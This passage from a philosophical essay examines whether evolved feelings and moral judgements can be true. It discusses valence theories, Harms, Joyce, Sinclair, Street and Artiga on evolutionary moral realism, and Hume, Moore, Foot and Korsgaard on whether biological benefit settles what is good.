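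According to the abstract of Carruthers's 2018 paper, both of the theories he compared treated valence as directly motivating. By 2023, he held that valence motivates indirectly, by affecting the decisions that produce intentions. It can also draw attention to things the person already has an urge to pursue. *Pleasure and Desire*, which sets out this later position on the Brains Blog, describes the separate urge as the part of a desire that aims to change the world, and valence as the part that figures directly in decisions. On this view, the pleasure of coffee would lead to another sip because the drinker has a system that chooses whatever has the highest value.

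This is a good answer to Hume's point. A chess program that always plays the move with the highest score doesn't need a further desire for high scores, and the score can still be a prediction of winning that turns out to be wrong. But if a system uses the score only to select moves, it is natural to call the highest score an instruction too. The objection therefore shows that something must turn value into action, but not that the value itself must be a command.

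Experiments on rats separate liking from wanting, but don't show which theory is right. Barlassina describes rats with damage to the central part of the amygdala. Their faces still show pleasure when they taste salt, but they refuse to drink solutions that contain more than a little of it. This is a problem for the view that their pleasure is the command "more salt". Barlassina suggests that the pleasure still has the content "more of me", but the damage stops the command from having its usual effect. Carruthers takes similar findings as evidence that valence and the urge to act are separate. But he also needs to explain why the pleasure doesn't affect the rats' decisions, so defenders of both theories have to suppose that the damage breaks a link between feeling and behaviour.

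### What each view implies for the concept of good

If evaluativism is true, the concept of good could develop from feelings much as number concepts may develop from the sense of number. A person would already have impressions of things as better and worse, and the concept would let them think about what those impressions represent. Evaluativism would also explain how people can be wrong about what is good. For example, the pleasure of a saccharin-sweetened drink would be partly false, because it would represent the drink as more beneficial than it is.

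But people don't correct their impressions of value the way they correct their impressions of number. Someone who thinks one pile has more coins than another will give up the idea if a count shows otherwise. If "good" simply meant adaptive value, which is what Carruthers thinks valence represents, measuring adaptive value should settle questions about goodness in the same way. Yet a couple who use contraception know that sex won't produce children, and they don't conclude that it only seemed good. Carruthers can accept this, because he says that valence does not represent goodness "as such" and is more primitive than the concept of goodness. The concept must then get part of its meaning from somewhere else.

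If imperativism is true, even more needs explaining, because a command can't be true or false. "More of this cake" doesn't describe the cake, whereas "this cake is good" at least seems to. Someone who obeys the command might later decide that it was bad advice, but they would be judging it by its results, using a standard that the command doesn't contain.

Kauppinen suggests how a command could lead to something more like a description. An officer's order to load a gun is about an action, but if a private accepts the order, the gun begins to look to him like a thing to be loaded. Similarly, an antelope's fear may make a lion appear as something to run away from. Kauppinen thinks this kind of appearance may be what it is to represent something as bad before having any concept of badness. He calls such experiences "quite possibly crucial building blocks" of evaluative thought. On this account,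 the appearance of value can be accurate or inaccurate in some sense, but it comes from the command, so it couldn't have shown anyone beforehand that the command was right.

The reflexive view requires an extra step because its commands concern experiences. Someone who enjoys a cake would have to get from "more of this experience" to the thought that the cake is good, and then to the thought that it would be good even if nobody ate it. If the commands concerned the world instead, that person would need only the second step.

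The two theories also explain disagreement differently. Suppose one person enjoys Marmite and another finds it disgusting. For an evaluativist, each feeling represents Marmite's adaptive value, and both may be accurate if Marmite benefits the first person and harms the second. If it benefits both, the second person's disgust is a mistake. For an imperativist, the first person's pleasure is a command to eat more and the second person's disgust is a command to eat less. Neither command is mistaken, and they don't conflict, since each person can obey their own.

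## The view that evolved value judgements can be true

People who disagree about whether it is wrong to break a promise usually think that one of them must be mistaken, whereas they can easily leave a disagreement about Marmite unresolved. Some philosophers argue that evolution can explain this, because the history that produced moral judgements also determines when they are true. Others accept the same biology but conclude that moral judgements are all false, or that they are neither true nor false.

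### From a signal to a concept

A signal like the bacterium's is very different from a judgement. The fall in phosphorylated CheY concerns one cell and the water around it at that moment, so it can't be about another cell's food or food that is far away. People apply "good" and "bad" to strangers' lives, famines centuries ago and houses they may never build. They also combine these concepts with others. Someone who thinks lying is harmless can still accept that if lying is bad, getting your brother to lie is bad. That thought uses the concept twice without condemning anything, whereas the bacterium can't consider "keep swimming" without swimming. People also argue about whether something is good, and sometimes change their minds.

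In *Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, explains part of this step. He proposes that one part of the brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a score. He calls this score "valence", by which he means a number that controls decisions, not how pleasant an experience feels. If the thought "I'm going to get up" scores above zero, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If it scores below zero, another thought replaces it, probably one that involves staying in bed.

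Thoughts about absent things are scored in the same way. If the idea of a sandwich for dinner has positive valence, the idea of walking to a particular café and ordering one tends to score well too, because it includes the first idea. The second idea is a plan, so the person is likely to carry it out. Abstract concepts also acquire valence through experience. Byrnes thinks the score of a thought is roughly a weighted sum of the scores of its parts, so someone who likes the moon will tend to like the thought of visiting it.

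Byrnes regards the valence of a concept as a learned rule of thumb, not a judgement about anything in particular. If "capitalism" has positive valence for someone, that person's brain has learned to favour plans and futures in proportion to how much they seem to involve capitalism. The rule contains no claim about which policies are good. Byrnes uses this to explain a kind of argument that the blogger Scott Alexander described in 2014, in which one side links a vague concept to everything admirable and the other links it to everything hateful. Both sides can argue for hours without making a claim that could be true or false.

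However, a weighted sum is a poor model of how concepts combine. Suppose a liked thing scores 3, a disliked thing scores −3, and "the absence of" adds a fixed amount a. The absence of the liked thing should score below zero, so a must be less than −3. The absence of the disliked thing should score above zero, so a must also be more than 3, which is impossible. Byrnes revised his answer to such cases in June 2026. He now says that only the brain's learned guess at a thought's valence is roughly a sum, and that innate drives can override the guess, as when people enjoy imagining an enemy's defeat. He adds that someone who plans to avoid traffic is probably picturing the clear road. This is plausible as an account of motivation, though Byrnes says he hasn't worked out all the details. It doesn't explain how people reason with "if lying is bad", where "bad" has to keep its meaning whatever the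 thinker feels about lying.

Byrnes traces all these scores back to innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry. If he is right, human values come from evolved approach and avoidance. But he thinks it is an illusion that goodness belongs to the things people value. People encounter the world only through thoughts that already have a score, so the moon, for example, seems cool in itself. He suspects that this illusion misleads moral realists, who believe in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. He apologises for the suggestion, since explaining why people hold a view doesn't refute it. Even if his psychology is right, something could still make value judgements true.

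### Harms's argument for moral realism

William Harms claims to have found what makes them true. According to *Adaptation and moral realism* (Harms, 2000), anyone who believes that morality is an adaptation should be a moral realist. An earlier draft on the same theme, *The Evolution of Normative Systems* (Harms, 1999), gives the steps in more detail. One can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Human morality is an adaptation.
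2. Every adaptation has rules, which consist of what selection favoured it for doing and in which conditions.
3. If an adaptation works by producing signals, its rules give each signal a truth condition.
4. Moral judgements express signals of this kind.
5. Moral judgements therefore have truth conditions that no person or culture can change.

The second premise matters to Harms because it adds a kind of rule that earlier scientific philosophy had overlooked. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume recognised laws of nature and the rules of cultures. Moral rules don't resemble laws of nature, because people often break them. They don't seem to be merely cultural either, because a whole culture can be wrong. The rules of an adaptation can be broken too, and they don't depend on what a culture decides. For example, a lens in the eye can fail to focus light, and no culture can change the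 fact that selection favoured it for focusing light.

The third premise is the historical theory of meaning, which Harms takes from Millikan. Harms's rule is that a signal is true in the kind of situation in which the response to it has been adaptive. Vervet monkeys escape leopards by running up a tree when they hear the leopard call, so the call is true when a leopard is close enough to be dangerous. Harms accepts some odd consequences of this rule. If the monkeys sometimes gave the leopard call on hearing a python rustle in the grass, and climbing trees had helped them escape pythons, the call would be true of pythons too.

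To extend his account from monkeys to human morality, Harms describes what he calls function enforcement mechanisms, which produce a corrective signal when something violates another rule of design. Suppose selection favoured both sharing meat within a group and anger at people who kept too much. The anger would represent a breach of the sharing rule, so it would be true if the accused had broken that rule and false if they had shared. "That's wrong" would express the anger and be true or false under the same conditions, even if nobody could state them.

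If moral judgements work this way, some of them must have been true, because otherwise the responses would have brought no advantage for selection to favour. But Harms says that the truth conditions are relative to a species and its history, so they don't provide the standard for all rational beings that a follower of Kant would want. He also knows of no general norm that people ought to use their traits for the functions they evolved to serve. He is trying to explain what moral talk is about rather than to guide people's decisions.

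### Joyce's reply

Richard Joyce (2001) answers Harms in *Moral realism and teleosemantics*. He points out that Harms argues only that moral realism follows if morality is a product of natural selection, and Joyce rejects this conditional. He argues that someone who accepts the evolution of morality and the historical theory of meaning can still deny that there are any moral facts, because uttering false statements or imperatives can increase reproductive fitness.

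A false statement could spread because it is useful. If parents tell their children that a monster lives in the river, fewer children drown, so the habit of telling the story could spread even if there is no monster. Harms might reply that, under his rule, "monster" would mean deep water, because the danger of deep water is what made the response useful. This would be reasonable for a cry that children obey without thinking, but not for a word that people use to form other thoughts, such as that the monster has teeth and sleeps at noon.

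*Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements* (Sinclair, 2012) describes how a historical theory can account for such words, and cites Joyce's paper among the sources of the idea. Selection gives content directly only to simple representations, and people build others by linking simple ones together. "Unicorn" gets its meaning from its links to "four-legged" and "horned", so it can be meaningful even though it is never true of anything. The same could hold for "wrong" if it means something like "forbidden to everyone, whatever they want" and nothing is forbidden in that way. Believing in such prohibitions might still have helped people cooperate better and leave more descendants.

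If "stealing is wrong" only means "don't steal", it isn't true or false, however much it helped people's ancestors. Harms says that simple signals seem to be both descriptions and commands. His conclusion therefore depends on whether moral judgements still describe something, and the fact that they evolved doesn't show whether they do.

Joyce's reply shows that the conditional fails, but not that moral judgements are false. His later work makes a weaker claim. According to the PhilPeople summary of a 2016 chapter of his, evolution can explain moral beliefs even if they are systematically false, which puts the burden of proof on those who think some of them are justified.

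### What moral judgements describe and command

Sinclair applies the historical theory to moral judgements to see whether it supports either descriptivism or expressivism. Descriptivists think the judgement that murder is wrong represents how the world is morally. Expressivists think it instead represents a way the world is to be made, such as one in which nobody murders and everybody disapproves of murder.

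He first needs to know what moral judgements are for, and he follows the philosopher Allan Gibbard in thinking they help people to coordinate. For example, the members of a group could groom each other for ten minutes a day or for two hours, and either would be better for everyone than no grooming. Short sessions keep the group mobile, which suits members who resist parasites well but are bad at fighting off predators, while long sessions suit members with the opposite strengths. Natural selection might settle on a length over many generations, but that is too slow for creatures who keep meeting new problems of this kind. Talking is faster, and it is also less harmful than fighting, because someone who calls an act wrong shows a willingness to punish it without yet having to do so.

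If this is correct, the judgement that an act is wrong has the functions of stopping people from doing it and making them disapprove of it, and of anyone who doesn't disapprove. On the historical theory, all of this is therefore part of what the judgement commands.

Gibbard thought that moral judgements lacked a descriptive half. He reasoned that if they exist to coordinate people with each other, they don't need to correspond to anything else. Sinclair replies by imagining a group that settles its disagreements about sex by condemning whatever Anna condemns. Anna condemns all sex, so the group is perfectly coordinated, but its members are frustrated and their numbers collapse. Sinclair concludes that moral judgements must have spread because they coordinated people on behaviour that benefited them, which was possible only if the judgements were sensitive to which behaviour was beneficial.

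Input-based theories, such as Neander's, then imply that "wrong" indicates acts belonging to mutually disadvantageous patterns. Output-based theories, such as Papineau's, give the same result, because steering a group away from an act helped when the act belonged to such a pattern. On both kinds of theory, the judgement that an act is wrong has roughly the content "part of a pattern of action that is mutually disadvantageous; Stop it!" Moral judgements are thus pushmi-pullyu representations, like the hen's food call.

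Sinclair says this doesn't establish descriptivism, because the content the theory identifies isn't moral. Someone who understood all the words could agree that a practice was mutually disadvantageous and still wonder whether it was wrong. Expressivism hasn't been established either. The theory gives a sufficient condition for a state to have a certain content, but it doesn't rule out other content, so moral judgements might also describe the world in moral terms.

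If they do, people must have built the moral description out of simpler contents, as they did with "unicorn". Sinclair considers two kinds of content, descriptions and commands, and sees a problem with each. Descriptions of acts as painful, deadly or bad for fitness don't seem to combine into a consideration that nobody can ignore, because a person may not care about any of these things. Commands have the necessary force, but it is hard to see how a set of them could amount to a description. Kauppinen's example of a private who accepts an order, and then sees a gun as a thing to be loaded, suggests how commands might begin to do this. Sinclair regards both problems as challenges rather than refutations, and says that they should make us lean toward expressivism.

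Bergman (2021), in *Bargaining and descriptive content*, thinks Sinclair should have gone further and given up the descriptive half altogether. He imagines that Peter and Paul need one person to watch the fire and another to hunt, and both would rather watch the fire. Peter judges it right that he should watch while Paul hunts, and Paul judges the reverse. Either arrangement would leave both men better off than starving, so on Sinclair's account both judgements are descriptively correct. But the men can't follow both, so at most one judgement can succeed. Bergman argues that a judgement's content should include every specific condition for its success, and Sinclair's account leaves out whatever decides between the two arrangements.

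Bergman then looks for the missing condition and concludes that there isn't one. People are more likely to adopt an arrangement if it is easy to follow, brings large benefits, fits what they did before or has powerful supporters. The result also depends on who bargains better and who knows what, and no fixed way of weighing these factors would predict which arrangement people adopt. On this view, moral judgements are more like competing proposals than reports, because there is no regular condition for success that they could describe.

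His rule about success seems too strict. Suppose two honeybees dance to indicate different patches of nectar, and only one forager is left to follow them. Only one dance can succeed, but both may be true. Bergman's better objection is based on the ordinary meaning of "right". If the word means "morally required", it can't be both right for Peter to watch the fire and right for him to go hunting. The content Sinclair gives moral judgements fits "acceptable" better than "required", and people use moral language to express both.

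### Street's dilemma and Artiga's answer

In 2006 Sharon Street published the Darwinian dilemma, a more general argument against realism about value. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) concentrates on its moral version. If moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes, and evolution has greatly influenced which moral beliefs people hold, then either that influence was related to the moral facts or it wasn't.

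If evolution was unrelated to the moral facts, people have no reason to trust their moral beliefs. Joyce argues that if you found out you believed Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* only because you had swallowed a pill that causes this belief, you would no longer be entitled to it. If evolution was related to the moral facts, the relation would help the realist only if evolution shaped moral beliefs to correspond to those facts, which is called tracking. Street thinks the tracking account is bad science. Parents who believed they had special duties to their children looked after them and left more descendants. This explains why the belief is common, and adding that the belief is true doesn't improve the explanation.

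Artiga rejects three objections to tracking that he finds in Street and other authors. One is that tracking is less economical because it requires moral facts. Artiga replies that the existence of moral facts is a premise of the dilemma, so it can't later become an objection to tracking in particular. He compares the objection to arguing that a world without angels is simpler, and then that a world in which our beliefs don't track angels is simpler, which adds nothing to the first argument.

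Another objection is that moral facts don't seem able to affect survival. Street remarks that a creature can't run into them, fall over them or be eaten by them, so it is unclear how grasping them could help it survive. Artiga replies that realists already had to explain how moral facts can have effects, and that several have tried. For instance, if the wrongness of an act consists in certain natural facts about it, then the wrongness can have whatever effects those facts have. Street had asked which natural facts these are and why tracking them was an advantage, and Artiga leaves both questions open.

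The objection he takes most seriously is that moral beliefs are better explained by their effects on behaviour than by their truth. He answers that the two explanations don't compete. Cockroaches have fine hairs at the rear that respond to moving air. When a predator lunges, the hairs activate neurons that make the insect run the other way. Selection favoured this system because the neurons often fired when a predator was there and because the cockroach then ran. Neither would have helped without the other. Likewise, a full explanation of moral beliefs may have to include both their truth and their effects on behaviour.

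Artiga adds that moral beliefs might still track moral facts even if truth played no part in the explanation. On a model of Dretske's, an inner state may at first only correlate with something and happen to cause a useful movement. The state acquires the function of indicating what it correlates with only after selection favours this arrangement.

This is a good reply to the claim that explaining judgements by their effects rules out explaining them by their truth. It doesn't make it likely that value judgements track truths, and Artiga doesn't say that it does. Biologists can identify the predator without examining the cockroach's neurons, and they can see that running would be pointless without a predator. The moral case has no agreed counterpart to the predator. Sinclair's mutually disadvantageous patterns could be that counterpart, and they would also answer Street's question about which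 natural facts it was advantageous to track. But someone would then have to show that wrongness consists in being part of such a pattern rather than in something else. The obvious way to do so is to compare the proposal with what people judge to be wrong, but the reliability of those judgements is already in doubt.

Everyone in this debate assumes, at least for the sake of argument, that selection shaped moral judgement. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether the hypotheses Street and Joyce rely on are credible. If morality were a by-product of other abilities, Street's and Joyce's arguments would be weaker, but Harms would also lose his first premise.

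### A case in which the adaptive judgement seems wrong

Suppose that some of our ancestors raided neighbouring groups, killed the people there and took their food. Suppose also that men who joined the raids left more descendants than men who stayed at home, and that men who shamed those who stayed at home did too. Selection would then have favoured a disposition to judge it wrong to refuse to go on a raid. Most people today would say that this judgement was mistaken and that the raids were wrong.

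Harms would have to say that the judgement was often true. The shame enforced another adaptive rule, and it was true in the conditions in which enforcing that rule had been advantageous. He could say that it is false now if raiding ruins everyone who tries it, but then its falsehood would depend on the raiders' losses and not on the victims'. He could also point to other evolved responses that oppose killing, such as sympathy, but their signals have their own truth conditions, and his account includes no way to rank one signal above another. He wanted a standard by which a whole culture could be wrong. By this standard, a culture that gave up raids and stopped shaming men who stayed at home would be wrong if raiding were still advantageous.

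Joyce doesn't have to accept that the raiders were right. He can say that their judgement was false all along and spread because it was useful. But if he says this because no moral judgements are true, he can't say it is true that the raids were wrong.

For Sinclair, the answer depends on who counts as taking part in the pattern, since a mutually beneficial pattern benefits each participant. If only the raiders count, refusing to go was part of a disadvantageous pattern and the descriptive half of their judgement was correct, but if the victims count too, the descriptive half was incorrect. The historical theory seems to require the first reading, because the judgement spread through the advantage it brought the raiders. Sinclair can accept this without approving of the raids, since he doesn't think the descriptive half is moral content. Bergman has even less to concede, because he would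 treat the judgement as a bid that succeeded.

Byrnes can explain both views of raiding. The thought of refusing to raid had negative valence for the raiders, while the thought of raiding has negative valence for most people now. A raider who had thought longer about the victims might have changed his assessment. But on Byrnes's account, careful reflection consists of further thoughts, each with its own quick score, so it could lead the raider to condemn raids without revealing a fact he had missed.

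Street would expect a case like this if selection did not favour true moral beliefs. A realist who says that the raids were wrong whatever anyone thought has to admit that selection pushed people away from the truth here, and then explain why it would have pushed them toward the truth elsewhere. On Street's own view, constructivism, value depends on what people value. She would have to ask whether the raiders' approval of raids fitted with their other attitudes, and it might have.

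Artiga can reply that a system may track something and still make many mistakes, as vervets do when they give the eagle call at aeroplanes, and that the raiders' judgement could be a similar mistake. But the vervets' calls count as false alarms because looking up brought no benefit on those occasions. Shaming the men who stayed at home did bring a benefit, so by the same test the raiders' judgement was a success. To count it as an error, Artiga would need another way to tell what moral judgements are supposed to track, which he deliberately leaves out of his defence of tracking.

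In this example, the raiders' judgement would mean something like "this man is staying at home when a raid would be advantageous". Its truth condition is neither goodness nor, strictly speaking, reproductive success. As with the bacterium's signal, past success explains the content without being part of it.

A realist could answer that people used the word "water" before they knew it was H₂O, and that "wrong" might likewise refer to a natural property that its users can't describe. Bergman notes that the historical theory identifies contents by what they refer to, so it is no objection to the theory that two descriptions sound different. The view is therefore coherent, but the realist still has to specify which property "wrong" refers to. If history determines this, it is the property that made shaming advantageous. Harms says his kind of objectivity is enough to justify people's confidence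 in their moral standards, and in this case it would justify the raiders' confidence too.

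## The objection that biological benefit does not settle what is good

A historian can accept that raiding fed the raiders' children, and that selection favoured men who approved of it, and still think the raids were wrong without contradicting herself or misunderstanding the biology. Philosophers have based several objections on this observation, and people often treat them as one under the name "naturalistic fallacy". PhilPapers' *The naturalistic fallacy* separates three claims that the name covers: that moral concepts have definitions in natural terms, that moral properties are natural properties, and that one can derive an "ought" from premises containing only "is". An argument against one of these claims may not refute the other two.

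### Hume on "is" and "ought"

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complains that writers on morals begin with statements about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then switch without warning to statements using "ought". Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wants them to explain it and justify deriving it from the earlier statements.

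The argument "Sugar keeps this bacterium alive, so this bacterium ought to have sugar" is invalid, because its premise can be true while its conclusion is false. Adding the premise "every cell ought to have what keeps it alive" would make the argument valid, but no biologist discovered that premise, and anyone who takes an antibiotic to kill bacteria rejects it.

If Hume is right, no list of facts about what organisms do, need or evolved to do entails a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. An argument from biology to such a conclusion would also need a premise linking facts to values, and someone would have to defend that premise. Hume's point doesn't show that every such premise is false.

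Another of Hume's examples is more awkward for a biological theory of value. An acorn falls beneath an oak, and the sapling grows until it overtops and destroys the parent tree. The sapling has the same relation to the oak as a murderer has to the parent he kills, yet nobody thinks it guilty. Hume considers the reply that a sapling has no will, and answers that a will is only a different cause of the same relation. His answer is too quick, since the will may be part of what people condemn. But the sapling gains light and the oak loses its life, and we can describe these benefits and harms completely without finding anything morally wrong. Hume concludes that the wrongness of murder lies in the disapproval people feel when they consider it, but the gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't establish this further claim.

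Some philosophers think that a thing's function can establish what it ought to do. Bloomfield (2022), in *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology*, borrows an example attributed to the logician Arthur Prior, in which a man's being a sea captain implies that he should do whatever sea captains should do. Bloomfield says that, likewise, a heart ought to do what hearts ought to do, which is to circulate blood. The inference is valid, but by the same reasoning a hired killer ought to do whatever hired killers ought to do. Either "ought" here only describes what the job involves, or we still need to know whether there is anything that hired killers ought to do because they are hired killers.

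### Moore's open question

The English philosopher G. E. Moore objected to definitions of "good". In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he compares the word with "yellow". Physicists can say which vibrations of light correspond to yellow, but those vibrations aren't what people mean by the word. All good things may similarly share some other property, and Moore calls it the "naturalistic fallacy" to think that naming this property defines "good".

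Moore tests a proposed definition of "good" by asking whether a thing that satisfies it is good. If the definition were correct, the question would be pointless, like asking whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. But someone who understands every word can seriously ask, "This trait helps the animal survive and reproduce, but is it good?" Moore would conclude that "good" doesn't mean "adaptive".

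Moore was arguing particularly against the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who tended to treat "more evolved" as meaning "higher". In the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore pointed out that Darwin's theory explains only "the survival of the fittest to survive". If the earth cooled and some species that we consider far lower outlasted us, the theory would explain that equally well. Moore allowed that more evolved things might in fact be better. But someone would have to evaluate the results of evolution to find out, so evolution couldn't be the standard for the evaluation.

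Health seems a harder case for Moore, because hardly anyone doubts that it is good. *Naturalistic Ethics* argues that a scientific definition can only make health the normal state of an organism, or the state that evolution preserves. But what is good need not be normal, as the genius of Socrates and Shakespeare shows. Moore didn't deny that health is good, but he rejected the idea that its being normal proves it.

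If the argument is sound, "good" is not a synonym for any biological term. Moore drew the much larger conclusion that goodness is a simple property outside nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, the philosopher William Frankena objected in 1939 that one can't simply assume such definitions are mistakes. In a more careful version of Moore's argument, the question seems open to competent speakers, and the best explanation is that it really is open. But a correct definition of "good" might also seem doubtful, just as people follow rules of grammar that they fail to recognise when a linguist states them. A long record of failed definitions doesn't help Moore's case either, because, as Stephen Finlay argues, if exactly one definition is correct, all the others should fail.

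These replies defend "adaptive" less well than they defend some other definitions. Even a definition that isn't obvious has to fit most of what competent speakers call good. But people often decide that something adaptive isn't good, rather than merely wondering whether it is, and learning more biology doesn't change their minds. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger risks her own survival and probably gains no descendants by it, yet most people think she has done something good.

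### Identities that someone has to discover

The realist's comparison of moral words with "water" is also a reply to Moore. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, a competent speaker could have asked whether it was, and the question would have been open in Moore's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) reports David Brink's diagnosis that Moore assumed two terms can pick out the same property only if they mean the same. Without that assumption, goodness could be a natural property even though no natural term is a synonym for "good". Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) is the best-known development of this idea. On theories of this kind, "good" refers to whatever property has regulated people's use of the word, whether or not they can describe it.

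Post, in *From Is to Ought*, describes how scientists discover that one thing is identical to another. Physicists proposed that the temperature of a liquid is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and kept the identity because the resulting theory explained and predicted more than its rivals did. They didn't deduce "the coffee is hot" from facts about molecules, or ask ordinary speakers what "hot" means. A concept can also change in the process. Einstein's theory implies that mass is not always conserved, which earlier physicists would have denied, but its concept of mass is close enough to the old one to keep the name. Post argues that Hume's gap and Moore's question are both irrelevant to a theory built this way.

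This is the best reply to Moore. It shows that goodness could be identical to a biological property, but it doesn't support any particular identity. The identity proposed for temperature succeeded because of what it explained. Identifying goodness with adaptive value would explain why people call food, warmth and friendship good, but it would also imply that praise for the kidney donor is a mistake. A naturalist can choose a better property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the proposal that being good is being conducive to social cooperation. If people evolved to call things good only when they had that property, the evolutionary explanation of their judgements would support those judgements. This proposal fits the donor better, but it no longer grounds goodness in what benefits the individual organism. It also has trouble with the raiders, who cooperated very well with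 each other. Post himself denies that anyone can infer moral principles from biological ones.

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that "good" doesn't work like "water". Muñoz's *Moral Language and Moral Discovery* gives a version of their argument in which pleasure regulates our use of the word "good", while beauty regulates its use on a duplicate Earth. We say that only pleasure is good, and our twins there deny it, so we seem to disagree with them. If "good" worked like "water", we would only be giving the word different meanings, just as people who call H₂O "water" have no dispute with people elsewhere who use that word for another liquid.

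In an evolutionary version of the moral Twin Earth case, intelligent creatures are descended from solitary hunters, and their word "good" tracks what helped those hunters. They say it is good to abandon the sick, and we say it isn't. If each word refers to whatever regulated it, both statements could be true, and neither side would have anything to learn from the other. In *Milk, honey, and the good life on moral Twin Earth*, Copp (2000) argues that such cases do not threaten naturalism, but he thinks naturalism of this kind has difficulty explaining the normativity of moral claims, meaning their bearing on what people have reason to do.

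The main form of the objection is now the one given by Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, who argue that natural facts concern how the world is, whereas moral facts concern what matters and what people have reason to do. McPherson (2015) says in *Open question argument* that the most influential defences of Moore now appeal to the role of ethical concepts in deliberation. If a biologist tells a woman exactly how having a third child would affect the number of her descendants, she still has to decide whether to have one. By contrast, someone who knows that a glass contains H₂O, and that water is H₂O, has nothing left to settle about whether the glass contains water.

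Naturalists can answer that goodness doesn't always give people reasons to act, and that a definition may reform the ordinary concept, as Einstein reformed the concept of mass. Joyce objects that moral claims imply that people have such reasons, so a property that doesn't provide them isn't what people were talking about. Either way, a reforming definition can't show that goodness always gives people reasons, which was the point in dispute, because it drops that requirement from the concept.

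### Standards that nobody chose

A leaking heart valve is defective regardless of anyone's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics* accepts that biology includes such standards of defect, and that they may apply to fighting, fleeing and mating as well as to organs. Post uses these standards to argue against the view that all norms exist only from a human point of view.

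He seems right about that, but a standard of success doesn't give anyone a reason to want success. A snake whose venom gland has stopped working is defective in the same way as the heart. Yet the person it has bitten has no reason to regret this, and a surgeon who could repair the gland would not be obliged to.

A more modest reply to the objection is to claim only that something is good for a particular organism. Korsgaard (2020), in *The Origin of the Good and Our Animal Nature*, notes that a gardener might say with regret that a fertiliser is just as good for the weeds as for the grass. The gardener can truthfully say this without approving of weeds. Hume's objection doesn't apply, because she hasn't concluded that anyone ought to feed them. Moore's question doesn't refute her either, because she has only said what helps a plant, without defining "good". "Good for this organism" therefore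 needs no further justification, provided that it is used only to report what helps the organism and not to settle what anyone should do.

### Foot on good roots and good wills

The British philosopher Philippa Foot wanted to go further without equating goodness with fitness. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), which Bloomfield quotes, she says that "good" has the same meaning in "good roots" as in "good dispositions of the human will". Judging roots requires knowing what they do in the life of that kind of plant, and judging a person's character likewise requires knowing what character does in human life. On this view, a vice is a defect in the will.

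The standard varies with the species. Foot says that being unable to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but most worker bees are sterile and are not defective for it. She also denies that choosing to have no children is defective. A person may have good reason to give up family life, such as the demands of their work, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". So a human life that leaves no descendants can be good, which any theory that equated goodness with fitness would have to deny.

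William FitzPatrick, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of natural teleology, thinks evolution undermines this approach. He argues that we need the history of selection to explain why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a noise, even though the noise is useful to doctors. Selection favours traits that spread copies of the genes behind them better than the alternatives do, and it favours an organism's welfare only when that helps spread those genes. If functions come from this history, flourishing is not their ultimate purpose, so they are a poor model for the virtues.

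Foot's defenders can avoid FitzPatrick's objection by using another account of function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Moosavi's version, in which a part's function is tied to the organism's flourishing, and biology doesn't determine what human flourishing consists in. But biology then contributes only the pattern of evaluation, which moves from the life of a species to the quality of its members. Whether demanding work is a good enough reason to remain childless has to be judged on some other basis, and Foot's remark about childlessness already relies on a judgement of that kind.

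Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, argues that Foot and her followers greatly exaggerate the philosophical importance of calling plants good. Expressivists can make sense of such remarks too. Unlike a plant, someone who learns that her will is defective by the standard of her species can ask why she should care about being a good specimen, and comparing her will to a plant's roots doesn't help her answer.

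### Korsgaard on what is good from an animal's point of view

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from the puzzle that people use the word "good" in two ways. They use it to evaluate things, as when they call a car good because it handles well. Korsgaard calls this functional or evaluative goodness. They also use it for the ends of life and action, the things worth having for their own sake, and she calls this final goodness.

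Whatever keeps a car working is functionally good for it, but this matters only because someone wants to drive the car. Korsgaard follows Aristotle in taking a living thing's function to be its own survival and reproduction, so fertiliser is good for a weed whatever the gardener wants. People who call sweetcorn good usually mean that it is good to eat, but the sweetest corn might reproduce badly. Even though some things are functionally good for corn, it has no point of view from which anything could be good or bad.

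An animal has a final good. It enjoys food when it is hungry, fears its enemies and works to keep itself clean. Its feelings respond to how well it is functioning and move it to act on its condition. In Korsgaard's words, an animal functions "by experiencing her good as a good". A final good is whatever makes up, or contributes to, the good condition of a creature that can experience its condition in this way. Sebo (2019), reviewing Korsgaard's book *Fellow Creatures*, explains that an external standard sets a thing's functional good and an internal one sets its final good.

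Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, calls pleasure a kind of perception of the good, which guides a healthy animal to what is good for it. On her account, pleasure is also part of the good, since enjoying the right things is part of functioning well. But pleasure isn't all of the good. Someone whose supposed friends secretly despise her is badly off even if she never finds out. So is someone who thinks her work is useless when it is saving humanity, because she can't experience her life as good. Korsgaard concludes that an animal's awareness of its good condition completes that condition, so consciousness neither creates the good by itself nor merely detects it.

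Unlike Foot's comparison between roots and wills, Korsgaard's account explains why hurting a dog seems so different from starving a weed. Her argument about which creatures have feelings is weaker. She argues that an animal's perceptions could guide it toward what it needs only if some things were, however primitively, welcome or aversive to it. Yet *E. coli* finds food by comparing concentrations, and the simulated cells of Egbert and colleagues did so with a single chemical reaction. Guidance alone is therefore poor evidence of feeling. Korsgaard needs separate evidence that a creature is conscious before she can say that it has a final good. Without that evidence, she can say only that the bacterium has a functional good.

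### Gene and organism, parasite and host

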